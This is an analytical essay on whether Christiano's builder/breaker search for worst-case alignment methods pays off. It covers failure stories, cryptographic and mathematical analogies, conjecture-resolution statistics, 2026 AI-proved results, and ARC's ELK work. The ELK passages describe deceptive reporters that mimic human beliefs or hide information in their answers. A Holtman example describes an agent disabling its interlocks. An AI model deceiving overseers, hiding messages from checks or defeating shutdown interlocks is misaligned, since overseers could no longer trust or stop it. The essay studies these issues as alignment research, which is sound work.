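A search by counterexample can be guaranteed to end only if everyone agrees on which worlds are plausible, and alignment researchers don't. Rohin Shah raised a version of this difficulty in response to Christiano's 2019 interview. He accepted Christiano's claim that clean algorithmic problems usually get settled, but he didn't think AI risk was a clean problem, because nobody had stated it formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "optimization" or "trying to do something". He concluded that it might therefore take longer to solve.

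Shah stopped there, but a messy problem statement is an even bigger obstacle to proving impossibility. People can often recognise a good solution to a problem they can't define, but a proof that no solution exists has to cover every method, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires defining what counts as a method and as failure.

Christiano's move to the worst-case version of the problem in 2021 makes it somewhat less messy, because researchers no longer have to predict what neural networks will learn. But they still have to decide which possibilities are plausible and how much more expensive a safe method can be while remaining competitive. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says it really matters whether the safe version is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. People could settle the question of expense by agreeing on a number, but there is no comparable way to settle what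 is plausible.

### What counts as a failure story

In the comments on the 2021 post, Shah asked how compelling a failure story has to be before the builder should give up on a method. He recalled an objection to iterated amplification from around 2016, that it would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. He thought Christiano's later argument about inaccessible information was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection, and asked why it had become a reason to look for a new algorithm.

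Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, "so I have a pretty low bar". He could always tell some story about how amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental ingredients. It took him that long partly because he had moved to applied work and partly because he hadn't yet worked out what a system must do to be safe in the worst case. He added that there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm, and that even in 2021 nobody had written up very clean arguments against his original hope. So the translation example was available for about two years before he drew the conclusion that now seems to follow from it.

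Shah also described a worry that seemed to defeat every method. He put it as a story with blanks to fill in:

1. Developers use an algorithm *A* to train a model for some task.
2. They fail to consider a circumstance *C*.
3. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in *C*.
4. *C* happens, and the model does something unsafe.

Shah usually couldn't say what *C* was, because a judge with AI assistants could presumably think of anything he could. He also didn't claim that the story was probable. But some way of filling in the blanks might be consistent with everything known, and Christiano seemed to require only that. The only defence Shah could see was a proof that the model would never misfire, which he thought was close to impossible.

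If this story counts, the breaker wins every round and worst-case alignment is impossible. Researchers would learn almost nothing from that result, since someone could tell much the same story about any complicated machine.

Christiano answered that Shah's story was roughly where he starts. He might begin with something even less detailed, such as "Your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened", and add detail to find out whether it could be true. He would first describe the model that training produced, which has to behave well in training and still kill people in some new situation. He would then try to refute his own story by finding another model that scores better or that training would reach more easily. If such a model exists, he hasn't explained why training produced the dangerous one. If he can't find one, he asks for more detail, such as what about the rule of thumb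 and the circumstance leads the AI to kill.

Christiano can't keep asking for detail until the story is complete, because a complete story would have to specify perhaps a billion parameters of the model. He therefore allows himself to ask for detail in any direction, but only "a bounded number of times", before he admits that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said that they didn't really disagree, but he didn't think he could replicate Christiano's intuitions and so couldn't apply the method himself. He meant this as a comment on his own ability and didn't judge how good the method was.

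The problem is more serious for the either-way argument than Shah's modest wording suggests. Mathematicians also use intuition to find proofs, but others can check a finished proof without sharing that intuition. A sceptic can't check an impossibility result in the same way if it depends on one person's sense of when a story has enough detail.

### A breaker who accepts too much

Another reader asked Christiano what "plausible" meant. The reader wrote that the approach becomes ordinary paranoia if a breaker can use anything logically and physically possible, but that a strict standard of plausibility turns it into the familiar practice of guarding against likely failures. Christiano replied that there is a spectrum and nobody needs to draw a firm line. He said the most plausible remaining failure can become less plausible over time, until it is obviously absurd.

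This is a good reply if the search succeeds, because the exact line between plausible and absurd stories no longer matters once every remaining story is absurd. But if every method has failed, it matters a great deal whether the stories that ruled them out were plausible enough. This is the case in which, according to the either-way argument, the research would still give us an explanation.

Several readers in the same discussion brought up bridges, which show how an impossibility result can be useless. No bridge can stand under every load, but knowing this wouldn't help engineers, because they design for a specified range of loads. Christiano said that if someone asked him whether a bridge could be made not to fall even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" He has the opposite intuition about AI. If he wrote some code and it began searching for ingenious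 ways to kill him, he would feel he had made an avoidable mistake, as with badly insecure software. He acknowledged that losing this intuition would, in some sense, change his conclusion.

Ofer's story is harder to classify. In it, no helper model is both useful enough and simple enough to trust. This is more specific than Shah's story with blanks, but Ofer doesn't explain why a helper that people can't check would turn out egregiously misaligned, which is the first detail Christiano would ask for.

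Ofer anticipated the objection that evolution is a poor analogy because it never selected for both properties together. Ofer replied that people don't know how to search for a model with both properties either, at least at a competitive cost. Ofer's story may be enough to rule out every method that relies on helper models if a story only has to be consistent with known facts, but it is only the start of an argument if a story must also explain how the misalignment arises.

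Christiano's story about atoms and imitative generalisation shows how easily the verdict can change. The first version gave a reason to reject the method, but it described a world that can't exist. Someone who stopped on finding that contradiction would have kept the method, but Christiano repaired the story and considers the method broken. He allowed that more detail might reveal further contradictions.

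One reader still didn't see why the story led to egregious misalignment. If people couldn't predict the things they cared about, the reader asked, wouldn't they notice and have the AI look for a different model? A breaker could answer that the AI might never find a usable model, which would make the method uncompetitive. But that is a new story, and the breaker would have to explain why every further search fails.

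### Assumptions that keep the search open

Builders can respond to a far-fetched story by assuming that the world isn't like that. Koen Holtman thinks alignment researchers are too reluctant to do this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that works out which action would be best in a deliberately altered model of the world and then takes that action in the real one. Holtman uses this design to build an emergency stop button and an interlock that should halt the agent before its intelligence grows explosively.

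In a comment on Christiano's post, Holtman attributed the reluctance partly to machine learning researchers' habit of assuming nothing about the function an algorithm has to learn. An agent mainly has to learn how its environment behaves, so researchers who follow this habit can't assume, for example, that the environment includes a powerful body overseeing the agent.

Holtman admits that someone can always construct a very unlikely story in which his agent is unsafe. For example, the agent's predictive model might wrongly predict that a plan to disable its interlocks would leave them untouched, and also predict that this plan would produce more paperclips than any other. Holtman would add the assumption that the risk of this error is very low, and support it with simulations and experiments. He asked Christiano whether this was a valid way to reject a failure story.

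Holtman's assumption that one specific failure is unlikely is reasonable engineering, but it goes further than Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns the general balance of influence between people and AI. If builders can do this whenever a breaker finds a plausible failure story, they can assume away every hard case and resume the search.

The earlier problem of finding a natural number at least as large as every natural number shows how this could go on forever. Suppose that each time the breaker names a larger number, the builders assume that this number doesn't exist, crossing out 1, then 2, then 3. After a million assumptions, the problem is still impossible, but they still have a new version to work on. Someone who understood why the problem is impossible would know that the builders need a limit on the size of the numbers, such as 1,000, which would then be the answer.

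An assumption is therefore more useful when researchers can explain why they need it. "No method works unless *S* is true" would be the kind of result Christiano hopes for, and it would still hold if researchers then assumed *S* and carried on. Christiano restricts himself somewhat by considering a new assumption when a story seems to contradict something he knows about the world, but he doesn't require himself to show first that every method fails without it. If he adds the assumption only because he has run out of methods, he may restart the search without having learned why it got stuck.

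Together, these difficulties make up the stall objection, which is that breakers can keep defeating methods and builders can keep changing the problem, without either side ever having to produce a final result. No single published source seems to make this objection in full. Shah raised the lack of a formal statement and the breaker's need for intuition. Holtman pointed out that unlikely failure stories are always available and that assumptions can remove them, although he was recommending the practice. Christiano reported other researchers' prediction of years without progress, and he himself admitted that the problem is imprecisely stated. None of them explicitly combined these remarks to infer that the search could go on forever.

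### The example of cryptography

Christiano's best reply is that theorists have started with vague problems before. He says in *My research methodology* that early researchers in modern cryptography told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually replaced these stories with formal definitions such as semantic security. Researchers studying proofs that involve an exchange of messages also began with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" and formalized them later.

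Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced semantic security in the early 1980s. Roughly, an encrypted message should give an attacker with limited computing power almost no help in working out anything about the original except its length. For every efficient attacker *A*, there must be another efficient attacker *A*′ who never sees the encrypted message and does almost as well. However someone chooses the message *m*, and whatever fact *f*(*m*) the attackers want to know,

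Pr[*A*(Enc(*m*)) = *f*(*m*)] ≤ Pr[*A*′(length of *m*) = *f*(*m*)] + ε,

where Enc(*m*) is the encrypted message and ε is negligibly small. Both attackers also know anything that is public, such as a published encryption key.

With this definition, cryptographers can prove that a whole class of methods fails. Suppose a scheme lets anyone encrypt messages with a published key and always encrypts the same message the same way. An attacker who knows that a message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and see which result matches the intercepted message, so no scheme of this kind is semantically secure. Christiano would like similar results for alignment, where a simple failure story becomes a theorem about every method in a class.

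Cryptographers have also made good use of added assumptions. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy, which holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, requires a key at least as long as the message. Later cryptographers built practical encryption with short keys by assuming that attackers can't carry out certain very long calculations. They still haven't proved that assumption, and Shannon's theorem is still true. By changing the problem, they got a more useful result than his, and they knew they had given up perfect secrecy to get it.

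Christiano concedes that most theorists get through the vague stage quickly. He thinks this is partly because the field's tastes have shifted away from work that is hard to formalise. He adds that very few people have tried his approach to alignment, so its vague stage may not have taken unusually long. He grants that theorists have firmer grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case, because they can specify every point and connection in a graph, whereas nobody can completely specify a story about the world. He considers this mostly a difference of degree. Theorists rarely write out the whole graph, and he can often make the important parts of a failure story exact, such as the formal language in which an AI reasons and the order in which it looks for proofs.

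Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, said in the comments that the analogy to that field had made him a lot more pessimistic about alignment, and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. He also asked what Christiano would do if proofs of alignment weren't feasible, or if nobody could be very confident that the definitions, assumptions and proofs were correct.

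Christiano wasn't sure how to answer the first question. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases in which experts' analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists can easily think of attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and systems remain insecure mainly because people have other priorities. For SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, he guessed that people already knew of a significant weakness in the security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. He also doubted that alignment was similar enough to security, since alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary.

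Dai worried about trusting a solution, but formal definitions can also be misleading about impossibility. If researchers define alignment too strictly, they may prove it impossible and learn only that their definition was too strict. Christiano's choice of cryptography as an example is also favourable to his case, because cryptographers did find good definitions. Their task was narrower too, because defining what a computation can extract from a message doesn't require a list of plausible worlds.

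Philosophy may be a closer comparison. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the alignment researcher Abram Demski observes that the game between builder and breaker is, to an extent, the ordinary method of philosophy. He prefers to treat it as a cooperative game and applies it to "deconfusion", which *Deconfusion* explains as learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. In philosophy, the game often doesn't end. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are justified and true but who don't seem to have knowledge, because they are right only by luck. Philosophers have been revising the definition of knowledge and finding counterexamples ever since, without agreeing on a definition or on whether one is possible.

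Philosophers have, however, found something close to an impossibility result for a large class of definitions. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that one method produces a counterexample to every definition of knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, as long as a false belief could also meet that condition. The method starts with a belief that meets the condition but is false because of bad luck, then adds good luck that makes the belief true. The believer is right by accident, which most people wouldn't call knowledge. Zagzebski's argument relied only on cases that most people would judge the same way, so she didn't need a formal definition of knowledge.

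### Results that don't depend on the exact line

Alignment researchers could use the same approach. Let *C* be the set of worlds that everyone involved accepts as plausible, and let *D* be the larger set of worlds that at least one of them would accept. Wherever the right line is, assume that it includes all of *C* and nothing outside *D*. There are then three possibilities:

- If some method is safe in every world in *D*, worst-case alignment is possible wherever the line is.
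- If every method fails in some world in *C*, worst-case alignment is impossible wherever the line is.
- If some method is safe throughout *C* but none is safe throughout *D*, the answer depends on the line.

A vaguely stated problem can still be proved impossible if the proof uses only failure stories that sceptics also accept as plausible. In other cases, the answer depends on what counts as plausible. For example, a bridge can be built to carry every reasonable load, but not every possible load. If alignment is like this, finding more counterexamples won't settle whether a worst-case method exists until theorists agree on which failure stories are plausible.

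Christiano's stories may not be the best material for an impossibility proof. He expects them to become stranger as they become more concrete, and he is happy to continue until they contradict an assumption that people might want to rely on. This helps in the search for a method, because a method that works in very strange worlds should also work in more ordinary ones. It is a disadvantage in an impossibility proof, because a sceptic can more easily dismiss stranger stories as implausible and reject the proof.

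## How often theoretical problems get settled

If theorists agreed on a precise version of worst-case alignment, the either-way argument would depend on Christiano's impression that precise problems usually end in a solution or a clear understanding of why none exists. He gave no figures, but others have measured how long mathematical conjectures stay open, and the histories of some famous problems show what researchers can learn before a problem is settled.

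### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the date when someone posed each one and the date, if any, when someone settled it. It updated the list in 2020. An average over the settled conjectures would make the wait look too short, because it would leave out all those still open. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for survival times in medicine. For each age *t*ᵢ at which someone settled a conjecture, let *n*ᵢ be the number of conjectures still open just before that age and *d*ᵢ the number settled at it. The estimated share still open at age *t* is then

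S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), taken over all *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*.

A conjecture that nobody has settled counts towards *n*ᵢ up to its present age and then drops out.

The result closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, mathematicians settle about 6% of conjectures within 10 years, 21% within 40 and 45% within a century. In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen (2026) admires how mathematicians can pose a problem and solve it unambiguously a century later. Alignment researchers probably can't wait that long, given Christiano's 2021 estimates of when AI will transform human work.

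Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. Their simplest model gives each open conjecture a 1% chance of being settled each year. That makes the average wait 100 years and the half-life about 69 years, well below Bergal's figure. Several other curves fitted the data about as well. Hisano and Sornette doubted that the data supported any meaningful conclusion, mainly because the number of mathematicians had grown greatly over the period.

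They still offered a best guess of 41% that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024, which nobody did. The 41% matches the model's chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still open in 2012, and at the model's rate of 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve years was only about 11%.

Both samples consist of conjectures that people remember, often because they went unsolved for a long time. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle. Bergal mentions this bias too, but adds that people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short.

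Christiano's experience probably makes theory problems look easier than they are because, as he acknowledges, academics usually pick problems they expect to make progress on. They also seldom publish anything about the ones they give up on after a month.

Worst-case alignment doesn't clearly belong to either group. Researchers didn't choose it for its apparent solubility, but generations of mathematicians haven't tried and failed to solve it either. Both studies also measure time in calendar years, so they can't show how much faster researchers might settle a neglected problem once many people work on it.

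Nor do they record what people learned about conjectures that stayed open, which only the histories of particular problems can show.

### Four problems about algorithms

The following four problems are precise and well studied. They are famous largely because they are hard, so they are weak evidence of how often theorists succeed, but they show what an unsettled problem can look like after decades of work.

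**Graph isomorphism** is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same except for the labels on their points. In 1972 Richard Karp listed it among problems that nobody could solve quickly or prove to be as hard as the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. From the early 1980s the best general algorithm needed roughly 2^√(*n* log *n*) steps for networks with *n* points. In 2015 László Babai announced one that needs about 2^((log *n*)^*c*), where *c* is a constant. In January 2017 Harald Helfgott found a mistake in the analysis, which Babai repaired within days. The problem is nearly solved, because the new bound is only slightly worse than polynomial, the usual standard for a fast algorithm. Babai's work left open whether a polynomial algorithm exists.

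**The matrix multiplication exponent**, ω, measures how quickly the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows with *n*. It is the infimum of all τ for which O(*n*^τ) arithmetic operations are enough. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and ω can't be below 2 because the answer has *n*² entries. Volker Strassen first improved on 3 in 1969, with a bound below 2.81. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached about 2.3755, and over the next 36 years researchers lowered this by less than 0.005. The last of those improvements came in August 2026, when Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reached 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

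Two months later OpenAI published an AI-written proof that ω is at most 2.25. The proof establishes the bound without constructing the algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reaches the same bound with an explicit algorithm and an elementary proof, which is good evidence that the bound is right. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also proves the bound and shows that no combination of the ingredients in its proof can give a better one. Researchers now have a new record and an impossibility result for the method behind it, but they still don't know where ω lies between 2 and 2.25.

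**Integer factoring** is much older. Carl Friedrich Gauss called for better methods in 1801, and the problem became commercially important after 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman based an encryption system on its difficulty. The number field sieve, which dates from around 1990, takes about

exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps to factor a large number *N*. This is far better than trying every divisor but still much slower than polynomial in the number of digits. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial algorithm for quantum computers. For ordinary computers the problem is stalled, and the impossibility side depends on another stalled problem, since a proof that factoring has no polynomial algorithm would also prove that P differs from NP.

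The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, is about how hard it is to approximately solve a certain kind of puzzle. Each variable in the puzzle takes one of *k* labels, and each constraint links two variables so that, for any label given to one, exactly one label for the other satisfies the constraint. The conjecture is that for any small positive ε and δ there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where no labelling satisfies more than δ of them. If this is true, the best known approximation algorithms for many problems can't be improved unless P equals NP.

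OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 include a claimed proof of the conjecture. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which surveys 38 groups of results from that release, lists the proof as formalised in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But Xie didn't run any of the Lean code, and none of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that mathematicians had not confirmed the proof. For now, the conjecture is best described as possibly solved.

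Graph isomorphism saw little progress for three decades, and the matrix multiplication exponent for longer, before each advanced a long way in a single step. Anyone who had taken the lack of progress as a sign of impossibility would have been wrong both times.

### The barriers to solving P versus NP

Trefethen still counted P versus NP as open in August 2026, and it isn't among the prominent October results that Xie surveyed. Most theorists believe that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, is smaller than NP. Theorists have proved three theorems, known as barriers, that show why familiar arguments can't settle the question.

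The earliest barrier is **relativisation**, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay published in 1975. They considered oracles, imaginary devices that answer one kind of question in a single step. With one oracle, P and NP become equal, and with another they differ. Many standard arguments have one program simulate another, and these arguments still work if every program can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle it is. A proof that works with every oracle can't show that P and NP differ, because it would also show this for the oracle that makes them equal. The other oracle likewise rules out any such proof that they are equal.

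Theorists then turned to circuits, networks of simple logic gates, and tried to prove that some problem in NP needs very large ones. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the limits of this approach in 1994. They called a proof **natural** if it relies on a property of functions that meets three conditions:

- no function with small circuits has the property;
- a substantial share of all functions have it;
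- a computer can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of values.

Such a property would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which have small circuits but look random. Most cryptographers believe that some pseudorandom functions pass every such test. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size. This barrier applies only to attempts to use circuits to show that P and NP differ.

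By 1990 theorists had a technique that got around relativisation. It replaces a logical formula with a polynomial that has the same values when its inputs are 0 and 1 but also accepts other numbers. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this technique isn't enough to settle P versus NP. Their barrier, **algebrisation**, gives one side of a comparison an oracle and the other side a polynomial version of it. The technique's known results still hold under this change, but whether P equals NP depends on the oracle. The barrier therefore rules out any proof, in either direction, that relies only on simulation and this use of polynomials.

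Christiano has a point when he calls such results consolation prizes. Theorists proved them without solving the problem, and each one covers a whole class of arguments, including ones nobody has written down. The results have also guided later work. In 2010 Ryan Williams used a slightly faster algorithm for analysing circuits of a restricted type to prove that some very hard problems have no small circuits of that type. His proof avoids all three barriers, though it is still far from settling P versus NP.

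The same history also supports the critics, because P versus NP is still stalled, even if theorists understand unusually well why. The barriers appeared 4, 23 and 37 years after Cook posed the problem, and theorists could prove them only because the problem was already precise. The barriers explain why it is hard to prove that NP contains hard problems, but leave open whether it does. A similar barrier in alignment would explain why nobody can prove that alignment is impossible, which would be very little help to a developer deciding whether to build a dangerous system.

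In 1971 and 1972, Cook and Karp showed that a fast algorithm for any one of a long list of practical problems would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An engineer who meets one of these problems has good reason to stop looking for a fast method that always finds the exact answer, and can settle for approximations without waiting for a proof that no such method exists. Alignment researchers would have a comparable result if they found a hard case and showed that solving it would solve all the others.

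Results that depend on an unproved assumption can also lose their basis. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for *n* variables that make a certain kind of logical formula true. Roughly, it states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in *n*. Theorists used it to derive limits on algorithms for many other problems. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that would refute the hypothesis if correct. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reported that OpenAI had released a Lean proof and that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams would lead an independent check. A paper from November, *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), still calls the algorithms "reported" and works from a different assumption.

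If the refutation holds, theorists thought for 27 years that they understood why certain fast algorithms couldn't exist, and they were wrong. In practice, little would change at first. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that neither algorithm is meant to be run. One of the proved bounds improves on trying every possible assignment only when the number of clauses in the formula has thousands of digits.

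### AI systems and open problems

Bergal's half-life describes mathematics before 2020, and AI systems may have made it obsolete since then. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), a group of mathematicians including Timothy Gowers then published a shorter version of the disproof, which they had verified themselves.

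Successes that companies choose to announce don't show how often their models fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and significant. A model has to write a Lean proof of each conjecture or of its negation, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. When Epoch AI published the test on 1 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved two problems and four other models had solved none. In repeated attempts with larger budgets, costing more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems, three with proofs and two with disproofs.

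By 29 October, the list of solved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had grown to 17 of 68. The list includes solutions from anyone, and many came from OpenAI's October release. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians would have needed about 49 years to settle that many. The comparison is rough because AI developers have paid special attention to Erdős's problems, but a gap that large is hard to explain by selection alone.

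OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times reported that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too.

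Outside checks have found many mistakes, but few were fatal. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, and Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an outside checking tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

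Other groups are getting similar results. In November, Turturean used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2009 conjecture about polynomials (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain problems. It comes from Christiano's own field and took 17 years to prove. The Lean software has checked the main theorem.

This is good evidence that many precise problems are being settled faster. It is less clear how this affects the argument that the research pays off either way, because the same progress also brings closer the powerful AI systems that alignment research is supposed to make safe. The search for a solution or an impossibility proof gains time only if proofs speed up more than AI development does.

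### Why the statement has to come first

Faster proof helps only when someone has stated a conjecture to prove. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models 200 recent conjectures, picked at random to avoid the bias towards famous problems. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the same model. No experts checked them, so nobody knows how many of the conjectures the models settled.

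Many of the counterexamples exploited careless wording. One used the simplest possible group and another used a graph with a single point, cases that the people who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude. The models gave these counterexamples even though they were instructed to read each conjecture as its authors intended. Mathematicians can usually fix such a conjecture by adding the missing condition, because they know what they meant.

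Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

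A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is one part of an official prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that five physicists accepted the claim on 10 November after comparing the Lean statement with the problem, although they didn't claim to understand the full 1,147-page proof. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the official description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI established. People still disagree about whether the proof answers the problem, even though experts wrote the problem down very carefully in advance.

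People who build collections of open problems have learned to expect errors in the problem statements. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) treats a computer-verified solution to one of its open problems as more likely to reveal an error in the statement than to be new mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) recommends stating easier variants whose answers mathematicians already know. If someone disproves one of these, a definition is probably wrong. Alignment theorists could test a formal definition of egregious misalignment similarly on cases where everyone agrees about the answer, such as the thief who tampers with the SmartVault's camera.

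Theorists don't yet have an agreed definition to test. If they gave an AI prover a definition that counted every logically possible world as plausible, it might quickly produce a valid proof that no method is safe. That proof would be as uninformative as the graph with a single point. AI systems could help sooner with small, exact models, such as the one where a single hack affects two cameras, though theorists would still have to judge what each model leaves out.

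## What the searches have produced since 2020

ARC's record is the most direct evidence on whether worst-case alignment research pays off either way, because Christiano founded the centre to do this kind of research. Since 2021 its researchers have found neither a worst-case alignment method nor an impossibility result for alignment. They have produced several partial results that settle narrower questions, and have restated the problem more than once.

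### Attempts to solve ELK

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues rejected their simplest proposal for ELK because training might produce the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, instead of the direct translator, which answers honestly. They then tried two kinds of fixes, starting with better training data.

One idea was to let a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool an observer and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the operator thinks of software flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives a wrong answer in training. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that simulates an observer who checks every flaw a human could think of. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator and fails only later, when the AI exploits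 physics that no human understands.

The other kind of repair was to penalise some feature of the reporter's internal computation. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. The breaker replies that the dictionary grows with the AI's model of the world, with no obvious limit, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator is simpler once the AI is large enough.

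Penalizing the reporter for relying on late results looked better, because the AI works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the final video, which the human simulator needs. The breaker responds with a case in which a thief rigs the camera first and only then decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, although nobody knows yet whether it will be. The reporter can answer "safe" at that point, without waiting for the final video.

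Christiano and his co-authors also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The human simulator uses only the predicted video, so it should work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The breaker proposes a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't. The check adds little to the simulator if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms.

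They were less sure about two other penalties. They couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would make human simulation slower than translation. They also considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations, and called their argument against this "very far from watertight".

By the end of 2021, they had found neither a solution nor the test case they had hoped would give reason to doubt that one existed. Several penalties seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they no longer knew whether there was any fundamental difficulty. If there was, they thought nobody had found a counterexample that cleanly captured it. They had concentrated on the mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones, which they guessed could be anywhere from 5% to 50% of what remained of ELK.

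### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered between $5,000 and $50,000, in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), for a training strategy that survived every counterexample found so far. An entry could win without solving ELK if it forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. ARC listed nine properties that a difficult world might have. For example, human simulation may be arbitrarily easier than translation, and tampering may leave no discoverable trace. A new method had to work in a world with all nine properties, or come with an argument that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other.

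According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), eight people shared $70,000 for proposals that arrived by mid-January. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 altogether (*ELK prize results*, 2022). Each mention was worth $1,000, so the prizes averaged about $7,800. ARC had offered $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break, but no prize exceeded $20,000.

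The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, unlike answers that reflect a person's mistaken beliefs. The breaker first replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Entrants then restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent with each other. The breaker next supposed that the reporter could hide information in what it said about things the video doesn't settle, including whether anyone had tampered with the camera. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world and gave prizes only to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

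Another winning idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, so that each reporter needs only a small change from the one before. The breaker's reply uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A predictor could track individual cells or "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid, and there may be no gradual path between the two methods. When a predictor starts to use gliders, the reporter needs an entirely new translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier.

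Some proposals were to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to other programs that predict human behaviour. They received only honourable mentions because ARC had a general objection, suggested by work in cryptography. The simulator might be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could find or reuse any part of it.

The contest added to the list of counterexamples but didn't change the position. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much different people's proposals would converge. This convergence is weak evidence that ARC had already found most of the natural ideas, because the entrants had all started from the same report, with the same examples and the same two reporters.

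### From answers to explanations

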